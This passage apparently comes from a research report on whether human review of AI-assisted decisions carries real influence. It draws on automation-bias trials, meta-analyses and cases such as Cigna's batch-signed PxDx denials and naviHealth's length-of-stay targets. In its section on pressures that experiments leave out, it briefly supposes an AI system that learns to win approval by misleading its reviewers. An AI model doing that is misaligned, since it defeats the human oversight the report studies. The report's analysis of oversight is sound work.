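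The aid raised overall accuracy, so anyone judging the arrangement by its results would approve of it. But the students with the aid scored almost exactly what they would have scored by always obeying it. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six of its wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen.

Professionals also make more mistakes when an AI's suggestions are wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. So when the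 suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists' expertise still determined the rating in many cases, but fewer than half.

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether training prevents this. In the summer of 2025, each of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, these physicians scored 14.0 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not affect scores on the three cases with unaltered recommendations, the average loss on the other three was about 28 points.

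The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that did make this comparison. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI, and so weaker as a safeguard.

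### Accuracy and influence

Most studies compare how well people and AI systems perform as a team with how well each performs alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, in standard deviations) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

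The same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, later used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). By October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons where the researchers had also tested the AI system alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and the studies vary a great deal. The agreement with the earlier result is still notable because the two sets of experiments hardly overlap.

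The negative figures suggest that reviewers do have influence. If reviewers had signed whatever the AI system recommended, the combination would have performed exactly as well as the AI system alone. Where the AI system performed better than people alone, a negative figure means that reviewers changed some of its decisions, on balance for the worse.

One experiment covered by the 2024 analysis used the same set-up for three tasks, including these two:

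| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For the hotel reviews, at least 4% of the final answers must have differed from the AI system's, and probably many more, since good changes would have offset bad ones. For the birds, at least 17% must have differed. People influenced the answers in both tasks, but they improved on the AI system's answers only for the birds.

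Many policies require that officials be free to override an algorithm, as a legal safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that both laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in harmful ways, which undermines this safeguard. For someone who wants to preserve human influence, a harmful override still counts as influence. A regulator therefore has to decide whether she wants people to have more say or wants better decisions, because one figure can't measure both.

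*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that illustrates the conflict. Fifty US physicians diagnosed written cases, half with access to the language model GPT-4 and half without. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access could have gained most of those 16 points by copying its answers, so they must have relied largely on their own judgement, unless they got poorer answers from it than the researchers did. This result is better than the one from Pakistan by the definition of human influence, but it may well be worse for patients.

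### When review improves decisions

The bird task suggests that review helps when people are better at the task than the AI system. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI system (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI system alone when it was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI system. If so, requiring review will reduce accuracy more as AI improves, and organisations will have a growing reason to treat it as a formality.

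Dividing the work may help more than having a person check all of it. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This division could give people full control over some parts and none over others, and a sign-off rate would not show the difference. The finding is only a correlation, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

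Explanations are a less certain remedy. The 2024 analysis found that they had no significant effect on performance, while the 2026 analysis found larger gains over people alone when explanations were given. But explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. If the AI system is usually right, an explanation that makes people follow the system more often will raise their accuracy while reducing their influence.

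*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that recent studies found stronger benefits when physicians were trained in AI or used it in a collaborative workflow. This is consistent with the Pakistani trial, because a course could teach physicians to use sound advice well without enabling them to spot a plausible error.

Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that helped with patients' referrals to specialists. The researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot, and did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans, and concluded that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments.

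That is good evidence against wholesale copying of unusual advice. It is weaker evidence about deference, because if the chatbot usually reached the conclusions physicians would have reached anyway, their notes would look the same whether or not they thought for themselves. Planting errors in the advice, as the Pakistani trial did, would help distinguish deference from independent judgment, but researchers can't ethically do that with real patients.

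### Instructions, accountability and rewards

A regulator who finds that reviewers defer too much might order them to check. Skitka tested such an order in a second experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The experimenters told some that they could verify the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught a third group about automation bias and how to avoid it. For half the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction from the aid.

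| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of six |
|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 |
| Taught about automation bias, and told to verify | 2.59 |

The lesson about automation bias produced a statistically significant drop in how often crews followed wrong instructions, but crews who received it still followed more than 40% of them. It didn't help crews notice events that the aid had failed to announce. The on-screen prompt and the second crew member had no significant effect on either kind of error. With 48 crews of each size, the study could easily have missed a benefit smaller than about one error in six, but adding a second person clearly didn't come close to eliminating the errors.

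A regulator who required two reviewers and a verification prompt for every decision would therefore double participation without getting much more checking. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, this would be a causal Goodhart failure, like the rule that made every reviewer sign.

Making reviewers accountable seems more promising. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) studied students in one experiment and commercial pilots in another. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Bodkin and colleagues cite this work to support their proposed comprehension audits, which they expect will make research staff feel more accountable.

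However, feeling accountable differs from being held accountable by a regulator. In a flight simulator experiment with airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that the accountability they assigned had no significant effect on performance. They found a benefit only when they later compared pilots who said they felt accountable with those who did not. Conscientious pilots might both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case naming a responsible person would change little. But in a thesis on accountability in work with automation, Wilkins cites a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as showing that accountability can improve performance.

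*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI system's accuracy. Part of the difficulty is that errors become rarer, so the bonus for finding each one has to rise. Suppose checking a file takes $2 worth of effort and always reveals an error if there is one. If one file in ten contains an error, a bonus of $20 per error makes checking worthwhile. If the AI system improves to one error in 1,000 files, the bonus has to be $2,000, and a bonus that large makes a cobra effect much more likely.

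Better AI may also reduce effort directly. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a study that found recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited more from a lower-quality AI system, and with a higher-quality one they did worse than inexperienced recruiters.

Another approach is to direct reviewers' attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy, plus a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

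The ratings came from three other language models. A physician who rejects a recommendation because the light is red may have looked again at the case and found the mistake, or may have deferred to three AI systems instead of one. Her override rate and her accuracy would rise either way, but her own judgement would have much more effect on the diagnosis only in the first case. The method would also work less well if all four models made the same mistake.

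### Time, volume and order

The physicians in these trials had plenty of time. Those in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, or 12.5 minutes each, and those in the GPT-4 trial took about nine minutes per case. Neither trial varied the time allowed, so they don't show how quickly review would deteriorate if a manager cut it to 30 seconds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an AI system's output becomes harder to check, which is indirect evidence that review would deteriorate.

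The trials also contained far more errors than most employers would tolerate. Half of the recommendations were wrong in the flawed-advice group in Pakistan, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong in the mammogram study. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) confirmed. Its participants labeled data rather than reviewing AI advice, but the same effect would make a reviewer who catches half of the errors in a trial catch less than half at work.

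Adding reviewers may not help catch rare errors. In part of that study, only 10% of the items were targets, and combining more people's judgements increased the share of targets missed. Suppose each reviewer misses an error 60% of the time. If three independent reviewers decide by majority, they miss it 65% of the time, because each is more likely to miss it than catch it. If a single objection can stop the case, they miss it only 22% of the time but raise more false alarms. An indicator that counts reviewers would have the same value under both rules.

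Experimenters know less about whether the person or the AI system should answer first. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI system's input, so the analysis could hardly test alternatives. Asking reviewers to commit to an answer first clearly helps measurement because it shows which disagreements they later drop. It should also keep the AI system's answer from shaping their first impression. But it takes time, and a reviewer with a quota could enter a careless first answer and then accept the recommendation.

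### Understanding what one reviews

Reviewers can only object to mistakes they are able to recognise. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether using AI affects this ability. They asked 52 software developers to complete two programming tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Afterwards, all the developers took a 27-point quiz without AI.

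The developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average (d = 0.738, again in standard deviations) and were not significantly faster. A summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The largest gap was in debugging, or finding and diagnosing faults, which is the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them to debug.

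The way people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they used it:

| Use of the assistant | Developers | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
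| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The first and last groups handed over the same work and would have almost identical adoption figures, but their scores differ by 47 points. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so more curious people may have both asked more questions and learned more. The experiment also covered only the first hour with a new tool, so it doesn't establish that experienced developers lose skills they already have.

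*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes that stronger claim, arguing that overseeing an AI system weakens the abilities that oversight requires. It bases this argument on earlier research on automation, not on a new experiment. If the claim is right, a company could keep the same reviewers and sign-off rate for years while the reviewers' approvals depend less and less on what they know.

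Measuring unaided understanding is difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Explicit warnings in the second pilot only reduced this to about 25%. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check compliance. An employer that tested its reviewers with an online quiz might have the same problem, particularly if their jobs depended on the result.

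### Pressures that experiments leave out

A participant in an experiment has little to lose by overriding an AI system. At work, an override may take an extra half hour, annoy a manager and require a written justification, while approving the system's output takes seconds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reviewers whose employers measure throughput need to be able to override without harming their careers. None of the trials described above penalized overrides in this way, so they probably overstate how often reviewers with quotas would act on their doubts.

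Liability could make human review more careful or less. A doctor who fears a lawsuit for missing an AI system's mistake has a reason to check its recommendations carefully, but she may also fear having to explain why she rejected one that turned out to be right, which is a reason to simply approve them. Which fear is stronger depends on courts, insurers and employers, and no laboratory task reproduces their influence.

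The advice in these experiments was also wrong only by accident or because the researchers had altered it. None of it came from a system that had learned to win approval by misleading its reviewers. Such a system's mistakes might be harder to spot.

Reviewers at work also use the same system for months or years, whereas Skitka's students spent just over an hour with their aid. Longer use could make people complacent, but it doesn't always lead to more deference. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations and then gradually returned toward their earlier practice. An override rate from the tool's first months would have understated how much those judges later relied on their own judgement.

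## Investigations and audits: gaming by firms and by states

An organisation can keep a person in its procedures while leaving that person almost nothing to decide. Experiments are of little use in explaining why, because the reasons depend on what an insurer, employer or government department has to gain. The evidence comes mainly from leaked documents, lawsuits, information requests and official audits, and the most detailed case concerns a US health insurer.

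### Doctors' signatures at Cigna

Many US states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators and patients therefore take the doctor's signature on a denial letter as a sign that someone with medical training judged the case. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes how the insurer Cigna obtained these signatures in bulk.

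Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on a list of conditions for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to one of Cigna's medical directors for denial. Former employees said that the directors signed these denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

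Cigna calls the 1.2-second average inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which Cigna and the patients suing it each summarise their case. But Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of the PxDx cases they had cleared, and one director's total for January and February 2022 was 121,000 denials. Those months had 41 weekdays. If she had worked eight hours on every one of them and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim on average.

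The savings depended on keeping review cheap. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual review of a denial, by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that this would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a full review cost $200, reviewing those denials would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the saving. Cigna added the test. It also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

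Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx denials and that the system simply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. On his account, people exercised their judgement when they wrote the list rather than when they signed the letters. They still influenced the outcome, since a different list would have produced different denials. But the signature suggested that a doctor had considered the particular patient, when the doctor had not seen the file and so could not object to anything in it.

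A slower review might have been no better. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying that his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although doctors need a test to find one. An outside reviewer finally ruled that the test was justified. A regulator who measured only the minutes spent on each case would probably have rated the second Cigna doctor well above the first.

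Cigna told ProPublica that the outlet's reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the system exists to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. In the scheduling report, Cigna says that its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a denial only if they agreed with it. That description could fit a very quick review, because checking whether two codes match takes little time. Cigna's summary doesn't give the most helpful number, which is how often the directors refused to approve a denial that PxDx had proposed.

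The courts have not settled the dispute. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' main claim, for unpaid benefits, but let some of them proceed with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Court filings describe this as a ruling on a motion to dismiss, which mainly tests whether the allegations would support a claim if true, although InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* calls it a partial summary judgment. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027. On 30 October 2026 the patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials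 Suit* (2026).

### Length-of-stay targets at naviHealth

At naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, a target put pressure on staff. The company manages rehabilitation for patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance programme for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each new patient with about six million earlier ones to project how many days of care the patient should need.

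In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that the company had pressed employees to follow these projections. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article by a critic of the industry, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

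For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff could hardly change the length of any stay and still meet it. If it applied to the average of a whole caseload, they would have slightly more room. An employee with 50 such patients would have 1,000 projected days, and the total could rise or fall by ten. She could give one patient ten extra days, but she would have to take any more than that from other patients' stays.

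An override rate might not reveal this constraint. Suppose she gives 25 patients two more days than the algorithm projected and the other 25 two fewer. She has changed every recommendation, so her override rate is 100%, but the insurer still pays for a total of 1,000 days. She has influenced only how those days are divided among the patients.

Even if the algorithm's projections were right on average, staff could reliably meet such a target only by adjusting stays toward them, unless individual patients' needs rarely differed much from the projections. Suppose those needs differed from the projections with a standard deviation of ten days. An employee who ignored the algorithm and gave each of her 50 patients exactly the care they needed would land within 1% of the projected average only about 11% of the time. Even over 1,000 patients, she would do so only about half the time.

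UnitedHealth said in 2023 that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, and said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. That may well be formally correct, but if employees can lose their jobs for departing from the guide, it strongly influences the decision, no matter who signs it.

The estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man whose cover for rehabilitation ended after about 19 days, is the lead plaintiff in a class action against the company. The case could involve thousands of people in 21 states, according to *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023). In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to proceed but dismissed others. Humana, another large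 insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

#### What reversed appeals can prove

The best-known number from the UnitedHealth case, a "90% error rate", comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800, so on these numbers alone, the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for denials in general. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can.

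Figures for all of Medicare Advantage raise the lower end of the range. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of these denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. So insurers eventually reversed at least 300,000 denials, or nearly one in ten.

The same article reports that 95% of appealed denials of skilled-nursing stays ended in approval, compared with 97% for requests that naviHealth had processed. The small gap suggests that reversal rates are high in this kind of care whether or not nH Predict was involved, so they are weak evidence about how much the algorithm displaced human judgement. The target and the threat of discipline are better evidence, because they concern what employees were free to do.

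NFP, an insurance consultancy, notes that a US Senate committee linked AI-based claims software to a surge in denials of such care, and that several state legislatures have considered regulating it. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only licensed clinicians to deny care on medical grounds. Cigna's denials already carried a doctor's signature, so such a law is weak if nobody checks what the clinicians do.

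### Employers who decide whether a law applies to them

Cigna and naviHealth are accused of reducing human review to a formality. Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer can benefit from citing a human step in its decisions, whether or not that step affects the outcome. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must commission an independent audit for bias by sex and race, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

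These duties apply only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. The tool's score must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. Employers judge for themselves whether a tool meets this test, and an employer who believes that its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several has no duty to publish anything.

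Employers have an incentive to avoid audits, because an audit costs money and poor results could help a rejected candidate who sues for discrimination. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

So fewer than 5% of these employers had published an audit, but the rest were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might use no automated tool, or might have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its recruiters keep enough discretion for the law not to apply. It might also be knowingly ignoring the law. The study's title refers to this ambiguity between compliance and violation. Anyone who used published audits to measure how much algorithms influence hiring would find very little influence, regardless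 of how much there was.

An employer's answer can also depend on which decision it has in mind. Suppose software ranks 200 applicants, and a recruiter interviews the top 20 and hires one of them after careful thought. If she never looks at the rest, the software alone has rejected 180 people. The employer could sincerely report that a person decides if it is thinking about the final choice, but would have to report that the software does if it is thinking about the shortlist. Agenda control on a committee raises the same problem when members choose freely from options that an AI system has selected.

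In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors did not establish what each company's recruiters did, so the difference is better evidence about the agency's review than about the employers' conduct. The audit assessed the agency and accused no employer of deliberate evasion, and an employer could answer that it had used the discretion the rules gave it.

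### When the reporting body writes the definition

US federal agencies have similar discretion over their own AI systems. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI. "High-impact" uses must meet minimum standards, including testing, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. A use is high-impact if the AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety.

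Each agency applies this definition to itself. The memorandum lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, but officials can determine in writing that a particular system doesn't qualify. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a standard if meeting it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. Agencies must report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary.

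This arrangement makes sense because agencies know their own systems best, and an outsider relying on a one-line description would often misclassify them. But the agency that decides whether a use is high-impact also has to do the extra work if it is. Consider a hypothetical agency with 100 AI uses, of which 30 would count as high-impact on a neutral reading. Twelve of those 30 have adequate human oversight.

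| What the agency does | Uses it calls high-impact | Waivers | High-impact uses with oversight | Compliance, leaving out waived uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies neutrally | 30 | 0 | 12 | 40% |
| Reclassifies ten uses that lack oversight | 20 | 0 | 12 | 60% |
| Also waives oversight for eight more | 20 | 8 | 12 | 100% |
| Classifies neutrally and adds oversight to 18 uses | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100% |

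Compliance rises from 40% to 100% across the first three rows, but people oversee 12 uses in each of them. Their influence increases only in the last row.

The agency in the third row has reported nothing false, which is possible because it writes or applies its own definition. Under a fixed definition, an auditor can disprove a claim of oversight that doesn't exist. But if the agency has moved the boundary, the auditor will find real oversight in all 12 supervised uses. To find the problem, the auditor has to examine the 80 uses that the agency left out and disagree with its judgement. Waivers are easier to notice because the agency has to publish them, so an agency that wanted to avoid attention would prefer reclassification.

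Firms can use definitions in the same way. In its formal answer to the lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna (2025) denies that the system is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. If a regulator asked insurers to list the algorithms that affect patients' claims, Cigna could leave out PxDx without contradicting its position in court. Cigna would have to include it if the regulator asked for every automated process that affects whether an insurer pays.

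The term "human review" is just as vague. Chan and colleagues warn that one AI company might use it for a quick glance and another for a detailed audit, which would make their figures hard to compare. They also note that a company's practice can differ from its written rules on what its AI systems may do, because managers may grant exceptions easily.

### Reasons for rejecting advice, but not for accepting it

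The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which cases officials should pursue and how. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it through freedom-of-information requests and publicised them in 2024. Officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but they can accept one without an explanation. Privacy International argued that this encourages officials to rubber-stamp the tool's recommendations.

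The size of the effect would depend on how confident officials are when they disagree with the tool. Suppose an official handles 100 recommendations and would reject 20 if she didn't have to explain why. She feels strongly about eight of those and has mild doubts about the other 12. If each explanation takes five minutes and she is behind on her work, she may reject only the eight. Her override rate then falls from 20% to 8%, even though nobody told her to agree with the tool.

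The rule also limits what anyone can learn later, because the department would have eight written explanations and none for the 92 acceptances, including the 12 she had doubts about. A manager checking whether officials exercise judgement would see only those eight explanations, all of them carefully reasoned.

The Home Office has said that the tool follows fixed rules and is not AI, that it helps staff to prioritise their work, and that a person remains responsible for each decision. Requiring officials to explain why they reject a recommendation also has an innocent purpose, since their explanations may reveal faults in the tool. Asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances as well would serve the same purpose and reduce the pressure to agree.

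The failure would be causal if the ministry introduced the rule only to improve the tool and then read the low override rate as a sign that officials were satisfied. In this case, though, the intervention lowers the indicator instead of raising it. The failure would be adversarial only if somebody designed the form to discourage rejections while assuring Parliament or the courts that people decide, and the documents don't establish that.

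### Misreporting in both directions

While Cigna and the Home Office have reasons to play down the role of automation, other organisations have reasons to exaggerate it. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged the founder of a shopping app called Nate with defrauding investors. They alleged that he had claimed the app used AI to complete purchases, when workers in the Philippines completed them by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero. If the allegations are true, anyone who used the company's claims to measure the spread of AI would have recorded a loss of human work that had not happened.

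Chan and colleagues expect companies to collect most of the data on automated AI research themselves, and warn that companies could understate automation for fear that governments will intervene. Individual researchers may also understate AI's role in important decisions to protect their reputations. The paper is less explicit about the incentive to overstate automation, but that incentive follows from its prediction that companies with strong capability results will publish them for marketing and recruitment.

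One of the proposed measurements compares AI systems working alone with people and AI working together. If the mixed teams do much better, that undermines a company's claims that its AI agents can work unaided. If the AI systems do better alone, the result may add to public concern about unemployment or about losing control of AI development. A company that sells agents and fears regulation therefore has a reason to report either result selectively.

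Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average but still distort comparisons between firms. Suppose AI makes 40% of the decisions at a software company that sells AI agents, but the company reports 60%. At an insurer under investigation, AI makes 60% of the decisions, but the insurer reports 40%. The average of the two reports is correct at 50%, but a regulator who used them to rank the firms by human influence would put them in the wrong order.

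A firm's incentives can also change. Suppose a company overstates AI's share of its decisions by 15 percentage points while seeking investors, then understates it by 15 points after a new law brings inspections. If the true share meanwhile rises from 45% to 60%, the reported share falls from 60% to 45%. The regulator would see an apparent recovery in human influence after the law took effect and might well credit the law.

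A company can tell investors that AI processes 95% of its claims and tell a regulator that a doctor signs every denial, and both statements may be accurate. The first is about AI adoption and the second is about human participation, so the company has made no claim about how much influence people have over the decisions. Comparing what an organisation tells investors with what it tells regulators is still an easy way to find cases worth investigating.

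### Gaming, neglect and overload

Suppose three departments each sign 1,000 AI-assisted decisions a week and spend 30 seconds on each. In the first, managers wanted a signature that would satisfy the regulator at the lowest cost. In the second, nobody has ever asked whether the reviews achieve anything. In the third, the reviewers used to spend ten minutes on each file, but the number of files grew twentyfold and the budget didn't. Only the first department is gaming the measure, but all three have a sign-off rate of 100% and the same time logs.

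The departments differ in how they would respond to a change. If the third department's workload fell, its reviewers would probably go back to reading files properly, while the first would be more likely to cut staff. If an inspector showed the second department's managers that their reviewers miss most errors, they might be alarmed, whereas managers in the first already know or have deliberately avoided finding out. These responses are better evidence of motive than the speed of the reviews, but an investigator with only one month's data can't observe them.

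Documents about savings are weaker evidence of gaming than they look, because honest organisations also count their savings. Suppose that one in five departments with very fast reviews is gaming its indicator, and that investigators would find a memo about the money saved in 60% of those departments and 15% of the others. Among 100 departments with very fast reviews, 12 of the 20 that are gaming and 12 of the 80 that aren't would have such a memo. Finding one therefore raises the probability of gaming from 20% to 50%, which is a good reason to investigate further but doesn't prove gaming.

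| Case | Evidence that the organisation chose the arrangement | Innocent explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Batch signing, monthly scorecards, savings that depended on cheap review, internal doubts about legality | Its lawyers approved the system, and it may have believed that checking codes was a sufficient review |
| naviHealth | A 1% target, with discipline for staff who missed it | Managers may have trusted the projections and wanted consistent care |
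| New York employers | A financial reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply | Many may have no such tool, or may have applied narrow rules correctly |
| US federal agencies | Discretion over which of their own uses count as high-impact | They may classify most uses correctly |
| UK Home Office | A form that makes rejection harder than acceptance | The explanations may help to correct the tool |

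The evidence of deliberate design is strongest for Cigna. The company built the batch process to avoid hiring more doctors, so overload doesn't explain it; Muney said that reviewing every denial individually would require many more doctors. Somebody also compiled the scorecards every month, which makes simple neglect a poor explanation. A former official who helped conceive the programme told ProPublica that colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", and that the legal department approved it.

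That consultation may suggest that Cigna knew regulators give weight to a doctor's review and looked for the cheapest process that would qualify, which would come close to the definition of adversarial Goodhart. But a company whose lawyers say a process is legal may sincerely believe that it has provided what the law requires. A court could find the reviews inadequate without deciding which explanation is true, so a victory for the patients might not prove gaming.

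At naviHealth, the pressure on staff looks deliberate, but its purpose is less certain. Managers could have set the target to save money or because they trusted the algorithm too much. In the other three cases, the evidence shows an opportunity and an incentive to game the measure, but not an intention to do so.

Neglect can also turn into gaming without any change in procedure. Suppose a hospital introduces quick sign-offs by accident, and an internal audit finds that doctors no longer read the recommendations. If the hospital keeps telling its regulator that doctors review every case, it is exploiting an indicator it knows is meaningless. The time logs from before and after the audit would be identical, so an investigator would need to know when the managers read the audit and what they told the regulator afterwards.

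A regulator may not need to establish motive before acting. Patients whose doctor has 1.2 seconds to consider their claim are in the same position whether the cause is greed, inattention or a shortage of staff. Motive matters more when choosing a remedy. Extra funding would help an overloaded department, but a department that is gaming would probably take the money and continue its 30-second reviews, and paying it for each objection could produce a cobra effect.

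### Which cases come to light

These cases are not a random sample. ProPublica could report the number of denials per doctor because Cigna kept a spreadsheet and someone let reporters see it. An insurer that never recorded how many denials each doctor signed would have no such spreadsheet to leak. Publicity may make these records rarer if other companies conclude that Cigna's mistake was keeping them.

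The cases also involve identifiable people who lost something. Patients have a reason to complain or sue when an insurer refuses to pay a bill, but not when it pays too readily. ProPublica reports that PxDx also approves claims automatically, and a doctor has no more influence over an automatic approval than over a batch denial. Those approvals attract little attention because they satisfy everyone involved, except perhaps people who pay higher premiums as a result. The public record therefore overrepresents decisions that hurt people.

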